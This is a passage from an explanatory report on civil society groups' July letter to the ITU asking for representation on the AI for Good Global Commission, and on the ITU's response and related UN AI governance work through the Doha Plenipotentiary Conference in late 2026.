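The signatories asked the ITU for three things:

- **A place on the commission.** They wanted "meaningful, independent" participation by civil society and academics within the commission itself, but did not name a number of seats.
- **A standing channel.** They wanted "structured mechanisms" through which civil society could inform the work continuously, whoever the members were.
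- **A clear division of labour.** They asked how the commission relates to the Global Dialogue, the Scientific Panel and other UN work on AI.

Only the ITU can grant the first request, because it appears to fill seats by invitation. It invited Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, to become a founding member, according to MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to Geneva, Switzerland* (2026), an announcement by her ministry. (The ministry also expected Teo at the first meeting, which would make her the fifth commissioner whose attendance is at least likely.)

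The second request, for a standing channel, could matter more than the first. One campaigner among 44 commissioners would get a few minutes to speak at a yearly meeting. With a standing channel, the ITU might publish each draft call to action, take comments for six weeks, and explain which comments it rejected and why. Hundreds of groups could then contribute and see whether their comments had changed anything. This process would take staff time, and the commissioners would have to let the public read unfinished work.

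Either arrangement could still favour well-funded groups. Even if a consultation is open, a group in Kampala may be unable to spare anyone to read a draft on AI agents. *Power, Rights and AI* (2026), an account of the week by Forus, a global network of non-governmental organisations, does not discuss the commission but raises this problem for AI governance in general. It argues that civil society in the global South needs sustained investment, "not only invitations", to pay for research, policy expertise and participation.

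The third request is the easiest to meet because it requires only a page of text. An organisation with two policy staff has to choose between sending evidence to the Panel, preparing for the Dialogue's session in New York and lobbying individual commissioners. It can't choose sensibly without knowing whether the commission will use the Panel's findings or pass its own ideas to the Dialogue.

### Is civil society really absent?

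Some of the coverage went further than the letter. Stokel-Walker described civil society and academic voices as missing from the commission, and reported Livingstone's view that civil society "was excluded". The signatories had written of an "apparent absence of meaningful" representation and, further on, of civil society's "limited presence".

The stronger claim is correct for universities but exaggerated for civil society, because two of the 44 members, Jesper Brodin and Father Eric Salobir, come from non-profit bodies. Companies and investment funds hold 27 seats. Insurgente's *La Comisión para la IA de la ONU nace con amplia mayoría* (2026), an article on a left-wing Spanish news site, also gives that count.

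Whether two seats are enough depends on what "meaningful" means. If it requires someone who answers to neither a government nor a company, Salobir probably qualifies, but Brodin may not because of his business ties. If it requires someone who works directly with people harmed by AI, or who was chosen by them as a representative, neither man is an obvious fit. The signatories seem to have meant the second, because they described civil society as a bridge to the communities most affected by technological change.

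### Livingstone and Access Now

Livingstone told Stokel-Walker that civil society should be included because organisations working with marginalised or vulnerable people are "quickest to hear the voices of those who are affected". Teenagers upset by a chatbot, for example, might call a children's helpline months before any pattern shows up in the developer's figures. Companies also know things about AI that others do not, which is the best argument for giving them seats.

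People call the helpline because something has gone wrong, so its staff may be good at noticing a new kind of harm but bad at estimating how common it is. The developer has records of millions of conversations but may not know what to look for in them. A commission with both kinds of member could combine what the staff notice with the developer's data, if the company agreed to share its figures.

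Access Now, an international digital rights group, did not sign the letter and took a harder line. Giulio Coppi, its senior humanitarian officer, told Stokel-Walker that the Global Dialogue had warned of AI's risks, while the summit spent the week listening to "what the industry say 'good' means".

On 15 July the group held an hour-long discussion, which Access Now's *Not AI for Good* describes as a "counter-event" to the summit. Coppi spoke alongside Luc Dockendorf, Luxembourg's ambassador for cybersecurity and digitalisation; Abeba Birhane, who leads a research laboratory on AI accountability; and Tina Mason, a researcher at Tech for Bad. They discussed exaggerated hopes for AI in humanitarian work, technology companies' role as defence contractors, and the UN's partnerships with companies that Access Now links to human rights abuses and armed conflict.

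Access Now must have planned the event before the summit, because its announcement was online by 6 July, the day before the summit opened. Stokel-Walker, however, presented it as a direct response to what the group had seen at the UN that week. The announcement does not mention the commission, so it is evidence of discontent with the ITU's general approach to companies, and only indirectly of opposition to the new body.

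Still, Access Now's criticism suggests a difficulty for the letter's signatories. If the UN's partnership with these companies is the problem, a few seats for campaigners would leave it in place and might make it look more respectable. At the summit, someone asked Annalena Baerbock how the UN could offer the global South more than "a performative seat at the table", and civil society groups could ask the same about themselves. The signatories were betting that they could achieve more from inside. Access Now does take part in UN meetings, however. Its *Oral Statement* (2026) records that one of its policy analysts, Franco Giandana Gigena, spoke in the Global Dialogue's session on human rights on 7 July.

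The disagreement matters most for military AI. Access Now and Amnesty International had recently launched a statement on AI in warfare with more than 350 signatories. The General Assembly excluded military uses from the Panel's and the Dialogue's work, and the commission's Strategic Overview does not mention them. The Overview does not bar commissioners from raising the subject, but nobody is responsible for doing so.

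### No public reply, and a changed web page

No public reply from the ITU was known as of early December 2026. The agency may have answered privately, or Bogdan-Martin may have met some of the signatories in Geneva.

The ITU did change the commission's About page that summer. The table compares a copy from 30 June with one from 19 August.

| Subject | 30 June | 19 August |
|---|---|---|
| Where the leaders come from | "government, business, civil society, and international institutions" | "government, business, and international institutions" |
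| New members | Not mentioned | "New Commissioners are set to join" |
| Type of body | "high-level multistakeholder group" | The same |
| Relation to the Panel and the Dialogue | The work will "complement" theirs | The same |

The ITU removed the words "civil society" at some point in those seven weeks, which could have been before or after the letter, and has not explained why. The sentence about new commissioners was already public when ECNL published the letter, so it was probably not written in response. The AI for Good Global Commission could keep its promise of wider "stakeholder perspectives" by appointing a trade unionist or a professor, but also by appointing another chief executive.

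Changing the balance would take many new members. Four more from civil society and universities would bring the non-profit and academic share to six of 48. The ITU would have to appoint 12 such members to match the 14 seats held by politicians and international officials.

The page still did not answer the third request, for an explanation of how the commission relates to the Panel and the Dialogue.

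### What happened between August and November

General web and news searches up to early December found no new commissioner, no report or call to action, and no evidence that any founding member had left. The commission's own members' page is little help, because a copy from 17 August displays only David Schwimmer of LSEG, a founding member.

The commission is not known to have met during the opening of the UN General Assembly in September, a convenient time for a meeting because heads of state and many executives are in New York. The ITU had promised only one meeting a year, at the summit, so this does not mean the commission is behind schedule. On 23 September, GZERO Media's *Can AI work for everyone?* (2026) introduced an interview about the risks and opportunities of AI that Fred Werner of the ITU gave on the sidelines of the Assembly.

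The UN's other AI bodies continued their work in these months. On 16 October, the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis to co-chair the second Global Dialogue, according to Joris de Mooij's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), another article for the Center on International Cooperation. The Scientific Panel began to publish short thematic briefs. The article describes the Panel and the Dialogue as "linked by design", because the Panel has to present its findings at every Dialogue. The governments' conclusions will then inform a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

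The commission has no set place in this sequence. If the 2027 summit is in July again, the commissioners will meet two months after the Dialogue's session in May and two months before the review. To influence the Dialogue, they would have to agree on something between their yearly meetings. They could more easily prepare a proposal for the review, but the ITU has not announced any plan for them to do so.

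Two signatories of the July letter, the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, lead a project that issued another letter in October, on human rights in AI governance. It had 84 signatories, most of them in the global South. Jason Pielemeier, who directs the Global Network Initiative, compared it with three other recent letters, though not the one to the ITU, in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026). He found that all four groups of signatories wanted independent oversight of AI and that three of them wanted shared standards. Few people had signed more than one letter, which he took as a sign of poor coordination.

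The commissioners could use these letters in their work on AI Trust. In September, for example, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems independently, published minimum conditions for the work of outside evaluators, with more than 200 signatures. Amazon, Google or Microsoft could accept those conditions, or say publicly which ones they reject, without waiting for the next meeting in Geneva. The largest of the four groups consisted of 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, who asked the US government to help secure more time to deal with the risks. Their appeal suggests that the commission's company members do not represent the views of all their employees.

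The ITU also launched a pledge on AI's climate footprint without the commission. It did so on 16 November at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, together with the conference's Turkish presidency. According to the ITU, signatories commit to "measurable actions", following recognised standards for AI systems and using power with low or zero emissions. The first supporters included governments, companies, research institutions and civil society organisations.

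The pledge resembles the commission's planned calls to action, and outsiders might be able to check the commitments. The announcement does not mention a role for the commission. It is too early to know whether the signatories will keep their commitments, but the ITU has evidently found a way to bring civil society into a voluntary scheme with companies.

### The conference in Doha

The ITU's member states could have settled some of the questions about the commission's mandate at the three-week Plenipotentiary Conference, which ended in Doha on 27 November. CircleID reported that 179 of the 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the formal record of the decisions.

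On AI, the governments agreed to promote secure systems that work with one another, support international standards, and help developing countries build skills. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists these among eight priorities for the ITU, along with children's safety online and the effect of digital technology on the climate. The list overlaps with the commission's plans for AI Access but does not include the commission itself. The article does not cover the report on AI for Good's finances that the ITU Council had ordered for the conference.

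No public account records a decision on the commission. The governments may still have discussed it or mentioned it in a resolution, but only authorised ITU users can open the provisional Final Acts. Those documents would also include any change to Resolution 214, in which the 2022 conference set out the ITU's work on AI.

Bogdan-Martin's re-election in Doha, which Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026) reported on 12 November, lets her stay on as the commission's vice-chair and oversee the secretariat for another four years. She received the letter in July and will still be in charge when the ITU chooses new commissioners. Adel Darwish, whom the ITU's *Connecting the world and beyond* presents as the new Deputy Secretary-General, will replace Tomas Lamanauskas, who at the summit had defended working without binding rules.
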